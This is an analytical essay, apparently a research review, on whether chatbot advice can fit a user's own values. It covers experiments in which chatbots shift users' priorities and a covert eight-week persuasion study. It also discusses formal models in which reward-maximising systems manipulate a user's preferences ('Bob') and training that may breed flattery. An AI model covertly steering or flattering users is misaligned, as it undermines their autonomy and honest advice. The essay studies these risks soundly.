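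Answering questions also changes how carefully people read the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and then tailored its answer to their replies. The others got an answer straight away. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. In the smart-lock task, for example, someone might say they would rather install the lock themselves. The chatbot would then recommend a self-install lock that would arrive in two weeks, although the instructions required installation within one week.

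| Share of answers people accepted unchanged | Chatbot asked no questions | Chatbot asked questions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers | 39% | 52% |

The questions are meant to produce some of this increase. The answers suited people better, and fewer people asked for changes on grounds of taste. But people who had answered questions also let more mistakes through. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not, and they felt better understood and less need to double-check. They did not report trusting the chatbot more in general. People accepted 60 per cent of the answers with a mistake on a topic the chatbot had asked about, and 43 per cent of the answers with a mistake elsewhere.

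People may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or an answer that reflected their own choice may have looked right at a glance. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a user's feeling that advice fits her is weaker evidence that it does once the chatbot has asked for her preferences and repeated them back. However, the planted mistakes concerned stated requirements, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure anyone's values. The change they found in what people accepted therefore does not prove that their values changed.

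A long interview may also make people more susceptible to the wording of later questions. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make standard laboratory decisions in conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot first asked some of them easy yes-or-no questions about their tastes. It asked others to make harder comparisons, such as between four musicians' fees, ratings and numbers of concerts, and to remember some of the details. In a problem modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the effect of wording was about the size of a shift from 50 to 60 per cent after the easy questions, and from 50 to 83 per cent after the demanding ones. Wording also mattered more after the demanding questions in a choice between driving and public transport, but not in a choice between restaurants. Few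 advisors would ask questions this demanding, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary questions.

### Advice that recommends nothing

A cautious designer might have the chatbot set out the considerations and leave the decision to the woman. Rahman's experiment, which found that a brief conversation moved people's priorities, tested a chatbot of this kind. The 200 participants, all adults in the United States, wrote advice for strangers about three real dilemmas from online posts, each of which set a person's own interests against ties to other people. In one, which was close to the woman's own, a person had to weigh a better-paid and more senior job in another city against a partner's liking for the city where the couple lived. In another, an 18-year-old had to choose between a sports scholarship and the law degree his stepfather wanted for him. In the third, a 23-year-old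 had signed a lease two hours away while still providing most of the care for a younger sibling.

Participants wrote about the dilemmas one at a time, and after each they filled in a different third of a revised version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. AI appeared only with the second dilemma, which 150 people discussed with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The instructions told the model to act as a "thinking partner". They named no values and told it not to promote any, recommend an action or settle the question. The other 50 people read a fixed text, compiled from the output of the same three models, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

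Rahman grouped Schwartz's values into four families and scored how far a person put personal concerns above social ones:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

The multipliers are the numbers of questionnaire items in each family, and zero means that personal and social concerns have equal priority. All four groups started on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. The effect of a conversation is the change in a group's score minus the change among the people who only read the text:

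effect = (score after − score before, with conversation) − (score after − score before, with text only).

The shift was 0.43 points on the six-point scale for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of it came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. People's raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell, but they gave personal success more weight relative to other values.

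The change soon faded. After the next dilemma, which people handled without AI in about six minutes, the differences from the text-only group were close to zero (between −0.06 and 0.08). Participants' ratings of the chatbot's likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities did not reliably predict whose priorities had changed. A sample of this size could have missed a modest link, but a user's comfort with a chatbot is not good evidence that it hasn't changed her priorities.

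People also reused the model's words in the advice they wrote. Rahman compared each person's advice with the messages they had received and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the messages the person had received, by 5 to 7 percentage points. But this borrowing did not explain whose values shifted, and people's advice did not become more alike.

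It is not clear why all three models moved people in the same direction. Rahman suggests that commercial models reflect the priorities of wealthy Western societies, which prize autonomy and achievement, but the experiment did not vary the models' values, so it could not test this. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the effect may come from people thinking about the dilemma for longer.

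The limits of the experiment matter for the woman's case. People were advising strangers, and they might hold to their priorities more firmly if their parents were involved, or they might confide more in the chatbot and drift further from those priorities. The values were self-reported, and the session took about half an hour. Rahman also did not score which option each person's advice favoured, so there is no evidence that the shift changed any recommendation. Because the last task used a new dilemma, we don't know whether people's priorities would have shifted again if they had returned to the dilemma they discussed with the chatbot. A shift that lasts only minutes is long enough to matter if the woman accepts the job while she is still chatting, but it may not be if she sleeps on the decision.

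### Options and arguments

Most chatbots describe the choices as well as listing considerations, and the description can favour one choice. In another of Pilli and Nallur's problems, people imagined being a professor and chose between two colleges. They chose a college more often when the chatbot described it as their current employer than when it presented both as new offers. The difference was about as large as a rise from 50 to 72 per cent after easy questions, and from 50 to 77 per cent after demanding ones. Describing one option as the current arrangement had a similar effect on a budget decision but none on an investment decision.

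The woman does have a current job, and she may reasonably prefer what she knows. But a chatbot could help her find out how much of her preference is just familiarity by asking which job she would choose if both were new offers. Leaving an option out has a simpler effect, since she cannot decide to negotiate for remote work if she doesn't think of it and the chatbot doesn't mention it.

A chatbot's reasons can change people's preferences even when those reasons contain no new facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate information about the budget. One framed it to favour cuts, for example by mentioning the schools and health care that the money could pay for. Another framed it to favour an increase, and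 the third was neutral. People's preferences moved in the direction of their chatbot's framing. Since the facts were the same, the likeliest explanation is that people weighed them differently, although the researchers measured only the resulting preference.

Some participants resisted the chatbot's arguments. About a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts reinforced their original position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the one that favoured an increase. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory. It covered a single issue, and more than a third of the people they recruited did not complete it. But if the resistance is real, these participants had views before they talked to the chatbot, and not just any argument could change them.

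This is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that people resist arguments based on values they reject but will still accept arguments based on values they hold, and a personalised advisor knows which values those are. The woman puts family first, so an appeal to family is likely to persuade her more than an appeal to ambition, whichever choice it supports.

When a chatbot argues for a conclusion, its effect on people's views can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency to people who had judged an act harshly, and for severity to people who had judged it mildly. Initially harsh ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two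 weeks later. Initially mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. People's views on how much punishment the acts deserved changed less consistently.

The experiment was small, and only 26 people contributed to the figures for mild ratings. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something a second time, the same direction the chatbot was pushing them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. If so, the shift may have outlasted Rahman's because people can remember an argument for a particular verdict when they meet the same case again, while a change of emphasis may leave them nothing to remember.

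### What the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next. The best recent test found little sign that detailed personal information gives an advisor more influence over a user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the chatbot worked from summaries of the earlier conversations, and for others, from a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. A control group used a chatbot that had no information about them.

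People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot, regret more of what they had shared or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. At the end of the first day, they were less inclined to follow its advice than the control group, which received ordinary advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The summaries did not exist yet, so the chatbot's instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off. The gap narrowed for those who had filled in the questionnaire.

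Using the chatbot repeatedly seemed to matter more. In all three groups, people came to find it more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. By the end they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Every group used a chatbot, so some of these changes may have come from taking part in a five-day study. Akbulut and colleagues also did not measure what people wanted from their relationships, so we don't know whether the conversations changed that.

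Memory may cause a different problem, which a study of closeness and trust would miss. Participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations increased their disclosure of personal information faster than other participants did, which gave the chatbot more and more to store. Rahman warns that a profile compiled straight after a conversation may record priorities that the conversation made prominent. Suppose the woman talks about the job for ten minutes, cares a little more about achievement for the next five, and the chatbot records her as "career-focused". That note remains after her priorities return to normal. In June she asks about a training course, and the chatbot recommends it because it fits the recorded values. Nobody has yet tested how often this happens.

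### Why eight weeks of persuasion did so little

The strongest evidence that chatbots have little influence comes from an experiment on everyday chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For some voters, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

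Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the first shift amounts to about 1 percentage point of support and the second to about 21.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of opportunity does not fully explain the weak persuasion, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people whom the covert arguments reached, and those with more exposure were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else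 seems to be a poor way to change anyone's mind. These users also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can quietly reshape its users' opinions on subjects they never ask about, but weaker evidence about advice. The covert chatbot was limited by having few openings to raise its subject, whereas the woman brings up the job herself, asks follow-up questions and reads everything the chatbot writes about it. But an ordinary advisor has no instructions to argue against her, so its effect is probably smaller than that of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues also measured that conversation's effect immediately, and people with stronger initial views may have moved less.

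In Teng and colleagues' experiment, people's moral judgements stayed the same after neutral conversations with an AI system about subjects unrelated to morality. This result does not show that neutral help with the moral question itself would also have left those judgements unchanged, and Rahman's participants changed their priorities after roughly that kind of help.

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to a slanted advisor. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view of social media and others a balanced one. People who heard the favourable view became more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later. An effect of this size might change the decision of someone whose two options score 6 and 5.5 points, but it would not move someone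 who could not bear to live far from her parents.

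## When does "consistent with the user's own values" have no definite answer?

If the woman's two possible lives are almost equally good, whether advice fits her values can depend on who gave it. Notation helps separate the cases where this happens from those where it doesn't.

Write R for her ranking of the options. It may depend on the conditions under which she forms it: the wording of the question, the order of the considerations, the options on the list, the way she has to respond, and what her advisor tells her. Call the advice a and everything else e:

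ranking = R(e, a).

Advice meets the value-consistency standard if the option that a recommends comes top of the user's ranking. If R gives the same ranking for every e and a, there is only one ranking to check against, and the standard works. Otherwise, somebody has to pick an e and an a to determine which ranking to use, and the standard doesn't specify which to pick.

Two pairs of economists developed this kind of notation independently. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write a person's choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is a frame, such as the order of names on a ballot or a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, write C(X, d), where d includes such features and also when the person chooses.

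Advice can be treated as a frame, but not all of it should be. Salant and Rubinstein use "frame" only for information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. To separate features of the options from the circumstances of the choice, Bernheim and Rangel imagine handing the decision to someone else. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is a feature of the car, while the order in which the salesman showed the cars is part of the circumstances of the choice. By this test, the information that the woman's contract allows remote work concerns the job itself, since remote work would change her weeks in the new city even if someone else accepted the job on her behalf. The decision to give promotion four paragraphs and her friends one line is part of the circumstances of the choice. A vivid description of loneliness in a strange city is harder to classify, and Bernheim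 and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line differently.

A chatbot's advice depends partly on how the user words her question. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2010) contrasts two earlier models, in which frames come from outside the decision, with one in which they arise within it. Her conversation with the chatbot has some of both kinds of frame, so a researcher can't easily vary the advice and hold everything else fixed.

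### Four ways for the check to fail

Sometimes no ranking exists. However anyone phrases the question, the woman can describe what each life offers but can't say that one is better or that they are equally good. A small improvement to one option helps to distinguish this from a tie. If she ranked the two lives exactly equally, adding £500 a year to one should make her prefer it. If she still can't say which is better, she probably hasn't ranked them at all, so there is no ranking for the advice "take the job" to fit or conflict with.

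A user may also have several rankings. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study ranked two bets one way whenever he chose between them and the other way whenever he priced them, with no advisor involved. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* explains that when rankings change with the description or the method of asking, no single scale of utility can represent what the person wants. Salant and Rubinstein model such a person as having a different ranking for each frame and choosing the best option according to the ranking that the frame triggers. All of these rankings belong to the user, so "the user's own ranking" doesn't identify a single one.

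In a third case, the advice determines which ranking the woman ends up with. She puts moving at the top after talking to one advisor and staying at the top after talking to another, so each recommendation matches the ranking it helped to produce. This is a bigger problem for the standard than a ranking that varies with the wording. A careful researcher could try several wordings and report that the rankings differ, but a woman who has spoken to only one advisor sees only the ranking that matches the advice.

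Finally, she may have a perfectly good ranking that nobody can discover.

| Failure | In the notation | What the standard wrongly assumes | What the check returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking exists | R(e, a) never ranks moving against staying | Her values rank the options | No verdict |
| Several rankings exist | R(e, a) changes with e | One ranking exists before the advice | Different verdicts for different ways of asking |
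| The advice selects the ranking | R(e, a) changes with a | Her ranking does not depend on the advice | "It fits", whichever option the advisor recommends |
| Nobody can discover the ranking | R(e, a) stays the same but hidden | Someone can find out what she values | A verdict that nobody knows |

These failures can be hard to tell apart when an observer sees what a person chooses but not the frame. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, under one condition, the same record of choices fits both a person with a single incomplete ranking and a person with several complete rankings, where the frame determines which one she uses. (The condition is that if she chooses an option from each of two lists under some frame, possibly a different frame for each, then she also chooses it from the combined list under some frame.) A purchase history is usually this kind of record, since it rarely shows how the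 shop presented the goods. An advisor that infers a user's values from such data may therefore be unable to tell whether she has one incomplete ranking or several complete ones.

### Two recommendations that both pass

The case in which advice selects the ranking needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose the woman cares about advancement and closeness to her family, and scores moving and staying as in the table below. She also has an offer from a smaller firm, which is even further away and has worse prospects. With weight w on advancement and 1 − w on closeness, moving beats staying when

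8w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 6(1 − w),

which simplifies to 7w > 3, or w > 3/7 (about 0.43).

| | Advancement | Closeness | Total at w = 0.50 | Total at w = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Staying | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| The smaller firm | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.35 |

One advisor recommends moving, and the conversation leaves her with w = 0.50. Another recommends staying and leaves her with w = 0.35. Neither advisor tells her anything false, and her scores for the options are the same in both conversations. If she then asks whether the advice fits her values, she will find that it does in either case.

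Whether the standard gives a definite answer depends on how close she starts to the threshold. If she had started at w = 0.70 and advisors could shift w by at most 0.10, moving would have come out ahead in every conversation and the standard would have worked. This makes rankings that stay the same under every acceptable way of asking an attractive basis for a repaired standard.

The smaller firm scores lower than both alternatives on both counts, so it loses to them at every weight. An advisor who recommends it fails the test, so the standard still rules out some advice. But this assumes that advice works by changing the weights. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a person who multiplies the value of each option by the number of advertisements for it and picks the highest result. For such a person, three advertisements would raise the smaller firm's score at w = 0.50 from 2.5 to 7.5,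 above the 5.5 for moving with one advertisement. Real people are presumably less suggestible, but most of Tversky and Kahneman's students picked an inferior combination of bets when nobody had added up the totals. The user is sure to reject an inferior option only if she compares it directly with the better one.

### Checking before, during or after the advice

An obvious repair is to specify whether the check uses the values she had before the conversation, the values she has as she decides, or the values she ends up with.

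Checking against her earlier values has the advantage of keeping the advisor from influencing the standard. But she may have had no ranking of these two lives before the offer arrived, and a researcher who asked for one would help shape it. The measurement would also have to be very precise. Moving scores higher at w = 0.45 (5.25 to 5.10), but staying scores higher at w = 0.40 (5.2 to 5.0). It is hard to believe that any questionnaire could reliably distinguish between those two weights.

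Earlier values also go out of date. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A change that comes from thinking the matter through is plausibly legitimate. Checking advice against the woman's values in March would count both kinds of change as departures from what she really wants.

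An assistant that holds her to those values might even keep her from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this risk at Google DeepMind. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's stored picture of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in current circumstances. At each step the assistant updates its picture a little:

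M(next) = (1 − λ)M + λV.

The user learns from experience, at a rate k, and also feels a pull of strength α towards the assistant's picture:

change in V = k(E − V) + α(M − V).

The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration. Without those, if circumstances drift by a steady amount v at each step, the two equations imply that the user's values eventually trail behind them by

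v(1 + α/λ) / k.

With no pull from the assistant, the gap is v/k. If the pull is as strong as the assistant's rate of learning (α = λ), the gap doubles, and it widens further if the assistant learns more slowly. The user may not notice, because in this model people use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches the values they hold, even if the picture and the values are both badly out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They assume the pull rather than measure it, and the idea that some set of values suits a person's circumstances best is contestable. Still, under this model, advice could fit a user's stored values perfectly and serve her badly.

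Checking during the decision avoids stale values, but people's values can change to fit the choice they are making, even when nobody gives advice. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to rate features of jobs before they knew of any offers. The students then chose between two imaginary employers. One offered an 18-minute commute and a private office but paid slightly less than average and gave little holiday. The other paid more and gave more holiday but had a 40-minute commute and a cubicle. The researchers placed one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, which swayed most of the choices. Students also came to rate the other features of their chosen job more highly than before, and those of the rejected job less highly, although a lively location has no bearing on the value of a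 private office. The weights they gave to commuting, office space and holidays shifted to suit the choice as well.

Another 80 students rated the features a second time while they were still waiting to decide, because a takeover might cancel one of the jobs. Among those who leaned towards the better-paid job, a combined score of desirability and importance, where lower numbers favour that job, fell from −0.11 to −0.23 during the wait and to −0.27 after the final choice. The scores of students who leaned the other way barely changed until they had decided. Simon and colleagues did not show that these shifts reversed anyone's preference, so the shifts may strengthen a leaning more often than they create one. But if a woman consults her values halfway through a decision, those values will already partly reflect the way she is leaning, and an advisor who gave her that leaning can expect her values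 to move into line with it.

That leaves the values she ends up with, but it is not clear when to measure them. *The Elasticity of Preferences* describes people who faced the same decision twice, six to eight weeks apart. In between, their preferences for the options' features returned nearly to their original levels. Those preferences then shifted again to support whichever option they chose the second time. Checking the advice against her values on the day of the decision could therefore give a different result from checking it a month later.

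There is also no agreed waiting time after which the influence has worn off. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* notes conflicting reports, some of constructed preferences that last for years and some of preferences that fade within minutes. Rahman cites a half-hour exercise, designed to change people's values, that still had detectable effects four weeks later. A long wait is also a problem because by then the woman has lived in the new city for a while, and both the job and the advice have changed her.

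Bernheim and Rangel discuss a simpler case in which someone prefers one option when choosing in advance and the other when choosing on the spot. Some people trust the earlier choice because they think temptation has not yet interfered with it. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. We can't tell from the choices alone which view is right.

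### What happens when a system optimises for one of these dates

A developer who trains an AI system to pass such a check is giving it a goal, and the choice of date then affects how the system behaves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out the consequences. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts in steps, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward, and the best policy (a rule for acting) is the one with the highest expected total. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets the system change the person as well. It has five parts:

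- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T, the probabilities with which each action changes the world and the person;
- R_θ, the rewards that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to what the system does.

If one policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the system should follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

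Their example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. In his ordinary state, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being exposed. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being exposed. Each step can be scored by the values Bob holds in his state at the start (θ₀), at that step (θₜ) or at the end (θ_H), which gives three possible objectives. The totals over three steps, starting with Bob in his ordinary state, are as follows.

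| Date of the check | Objective | Expose Bob every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ("initial reward") | Sum of rewards judged by θ₀ | −300 | 30 |
| During ("real-time reward") | Sum of rewards judged by θₜ | 100 | 30 |
| After ("final reward") | Sum of rewards judged by θ_H | 300 | 30 |

A system that maximises real-time reward converts Bob, because two enthusiastic steps outweigh one unpleasant one. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases. If a system can permanently change someone into a person who will on average be easier to satisfy, then over a long enough period its best policy is to do so. Shortening the period doesn't reliably prevent this, since some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click right away even though it later loses the user's trust.

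Final reward is even more permissive, because it ignores the preferences Bob used to have. Under this objective, converting him increases the reward even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer, resembles this objective. They suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

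Judging by Bob's initial state protects him only if that state was a good one. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective would be to keep him one and to bring him back if he ever lost interest. The objective also doesn't always preserve the state it starts from. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that judges by his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to stay one, though he is miserable at every step. The woman could be in Derek's position if she has always wanted a big career but dislikes it once she has one.

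Carroll and colleagues also examined five ways round these problems.

| Objective | Idea | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Judge by the states the person would have passed through without the system | Gives no credit for helping people to change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Maximise real-time reward, but forbid any change to how the person would have developed | Often permits nothing except inaction |
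| Myopic | Consider only the next step | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Judge everything by one "correct" cognitive state | Someone has to decide which state is correct |
| ParetoUD | Act only if every reachable state rates the result at least as highly as inaction, and choose an option that no other permitted policy improves on for one state without making it worse for another | Often permits nothing except inaction |

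ParetoUD generalises a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would accept a nudge only if the person approves of it both before and after. In the job offer example, if she would stay put without the advisor's intervention, ParetoUD forbids the advisor from steering her towards the move, because the move leaves her better off by 0.5 points at w = 0.50 but worse off by 0.55 at w = 0.35. If she were about to join the smaller firm, it would allow the advisor to stop her, because stopping her would leave her better off under both sets of weights.

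Carroll and colleagues doubt that a cleverer formula could do better. Their best argument is a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once she has some energy she is glad of them and wants more. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, but a formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike. The model leaves out whatever distinguishes them, such as the fact that only one of the influences is misleading.

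Adding the person's state of mind to the description of the world and using one big reward function does not help either, because the designer must still decide whether the Bob who is watching the theories or the Bob who never wanted to see them should judge that moment. Carroll and colleagues' examples are tiny and use made-up numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. But the model assumes that the system knows exactly what the person would want in every state, so more data about users or better measurement alone won't remove the difficulty.

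Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis and looked for something to add. Kanwal and Tran, whose "constructive alignment" sets limits on how a system may influence preferences, reply that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, because inaction always passes ParetoUD's test. It is also unclear what counts as inaction for a chatbot. If it refuses to discuss the job, the woman may let the offer lapse and so stay by default. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that developers need to understand why someone's preferences changed before deciding which ones to follow. That would help distinguish Bob from Diana, but the value-consistency standard doesn't require looking at how a preference came about.

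### Is this just ordinary vagueness?

Many useful words have borderline cases. Nobody can say exactly how tall a man must be to count as tall, but people call basketball players tall without hesitation. "Fits her values" could work the same way, clear for the smaller firm but not for the close call. Bernheim and Rangel take roughly this view of choice in general, respecting it where it is consistent and accepting ambiguity elsewhere. They also show that when inconsistencies are small, an economist who ignores them will be approximately right.

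The comparison is fair for a woman whose ranking is merely incomplete. The sensible verdict on "take the job" is then "neither", and a standard that allows this verdict loses little. The comparison works less well when the advice selects the ranking. Calling a man of middling height tall does not change his height, so he will still be a borderline case if someone measures him again. But if an advisor tells the woman that the move suits her and she ends up at w = 0.50, a later check will find a clear fit and no sign that the case was ever borderline. She may not feel any doubt either. In the first experiment by Simon and colleagues, students who chose between offers designed to be hard to compare rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 on average.

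People seldom seek advice when they already strongly prefer one option, so the standard "consistent with the user's own values" is vague about many of the questions it was meant for. It would be more useful if it were vague only in borderline cases.

### Friends do it too

Human advisors also change what people care about, and we don't usually conclude that friends should stop giving advice. Carroll and colleagues find it encouraging that people mostly manage to help in acceptable ways, even though they have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing. AI systems might manage it too.

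None of this fixes the standard, which works no better for judging a friend's advice than a chatbot's. People usually judge a friend's advice instead by whether the friend was honest, whether they knew the situation and whether they had something to gain.

Chatbots may also differ from human advisors in degree. Teng and colleagues suggest that the changes they found in moral judgements lasted because chatbots can tailor arguments more precisely, and from more perspectives, than people usually can, but their experiment did not compare chatbots with human advisors. The greater variety among human advisors seems more important. The woman can ask her mother, who wants her nearby, and a former boss who left home at twenty, and allow for the bias of each. Asking three chatbots may not protect her in the same way, because the three in Rahman's experiment all moved people's priorities in the same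 direction.

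## Do current measures of value-aligned AI advice avoid the problem?

To measure whether advice fits the woman's values, a researcher needs an observable stand-in for them, such as her questionnaire answers, a past purchase, or her opinion after the conversation. Four studies from 2026 use different stand-ins. Park and colleagues scored people's values before showing them any advice. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested shopping assistants on simulated customers who gradually learn what they want. Sharma and colleagues searched real conversations for signs that users' judgments or actions went against their own values. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire that asks people whether a system understood what mattered to them and acted on it.

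| Study | What stands in for the user's values | When researchers fix it | Could the advisor have shaped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Which of two competing values scores higher on a questionnaire | Before the advice | No |
| Saracay and colleagues | The features of one item that a real customer bought or rated highly | Before the conversation | No, because the model rules it out |
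| Sharma and colleagues | What the user writes, including any regret | During the conversation | Yes |
| Hegemann and colleagues | The user's impression of the system | After the interaction | Yes |

The advisor cannot influence the two standards fixed before the conversation, which are a values questionnaire and the goals given to simulated customers. But a questionnaire does not determine which option a person's values favour, and the simulated customers have a definite goal only because the researchers gave them one. Measures taken during or after the conversation can reflect changes that the advisor caused.

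### One value, two recommendations

Park and colleagues had 121 adults in the United States and Britain fill in a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which is based on Schwartz's theory. Each participant then read eight dilemmas, each between two values. In one, the user's best friend is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the user is burned out and has a major presentation to prepare for Monday. If a participant scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers counted going to the party as the decision that fit that person's values.

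They wrote four replies to each dilemma, so that either value could support either option. The replies about Maya's party ran roughly as follows.

| | Reasons from benevolence | Reasons from achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Maya has always supported you and needs you there | Turning up shows that you can handle a demanding week |
| Stay at home | You are too tired to be good company, and can see her when you have more to give | The presentation is a test of your ability, and you need to prepare |

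Someone who puts benevolence first would see three of these, each from a different chatbot. One advises going for Maya's sake, which matches both the person's decision and their reasons. Another advises going for the sake of their own reputation, which matches only the decision. The third advises staying at home for Maya's sake, which matches only the reasons.

Participants said which chatbot they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision themselves. They picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option in 40 per cent of cases, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision in 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision in 29 per cent.

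Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative grounded in what they care about. But the researchers never asked participants what they would do, so the "opposite" option may often have been the one they wanted. Eighty-eight per cent of participants put concern for others above personal success, so in half of the dilemmas the chatbot that matched only their reasons usually gave them an unselfish argument for the self-interested option. The preference for this chatbot seemed to be stronger in those dilemmas, as we would expect if some people wanted the self-interested option and welcomed an unselfish reason to choose it. This result would also fit Park and colleagues' suggestion, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

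The replies themselves are more informative about the standard. In another dilemma, a parent in corporate finance must choose between the job that supports the family and an art residency. Security seems to favour the job, but one reply used it to argue for the residency, saying that the family's safety depends on a parent who stays healthy. Readers could still tell which value such arguments drew on. Without knowing which value the researchers had in mind, they identified it 88 per cent of the time when it supported the less obvious option, compared with 92 per cent when it supported the more obvious one.

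So the questionnaire can show, independently of the advice, that a person puts benevolence first, but not that she should go to the party. Two language models and a group of human readers took that second step by judging which option would normally fit each value. Medical researchers have to take the same step when they check whether patients' choices match their stated values.

Park and colleagues also picked dilemmas in which the step is unusually easy. They searched 200 everyday dilemmas for ones that set opposite values in Schwartz's circle against each other. Using one of the language models, they found only 57, and 18 remained after further checks. Most of the others involved neighbouring values, such as care for one person and the security of a family, which tend to go together. A ranking of values is even less likely to decide those dilemmas. The woman's choice between her career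 and her family is one of the easier ones.

A good match did not always make people willing to hand over a decision, either. Participants considered six new tasks, including a quarrel with someone close to them and screening job candidates, without seeing what the chatbots would say. In 12 per cent of cases they would not consult any of the three chatbots, and in 38 per cent they would not let any of them act. They declined to have a chatbot draft a message to a friend in 27 per cent of cases, even though they could edit it before sending. The chatbot that matched only their reasons also lost its lead, and none of the three was clearly ahead.

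People whose scores on the competing values were further apart refused the drafting offers more often. Of the third of participants with the widest gaps, 41 per cent refused all three offers, compared with 16 per cent of the third with the narrowest. This finding was exploratory, but it suggests that people whose values most clearly favour one option may also be the least interested in help.

### Preferences that wait to be found

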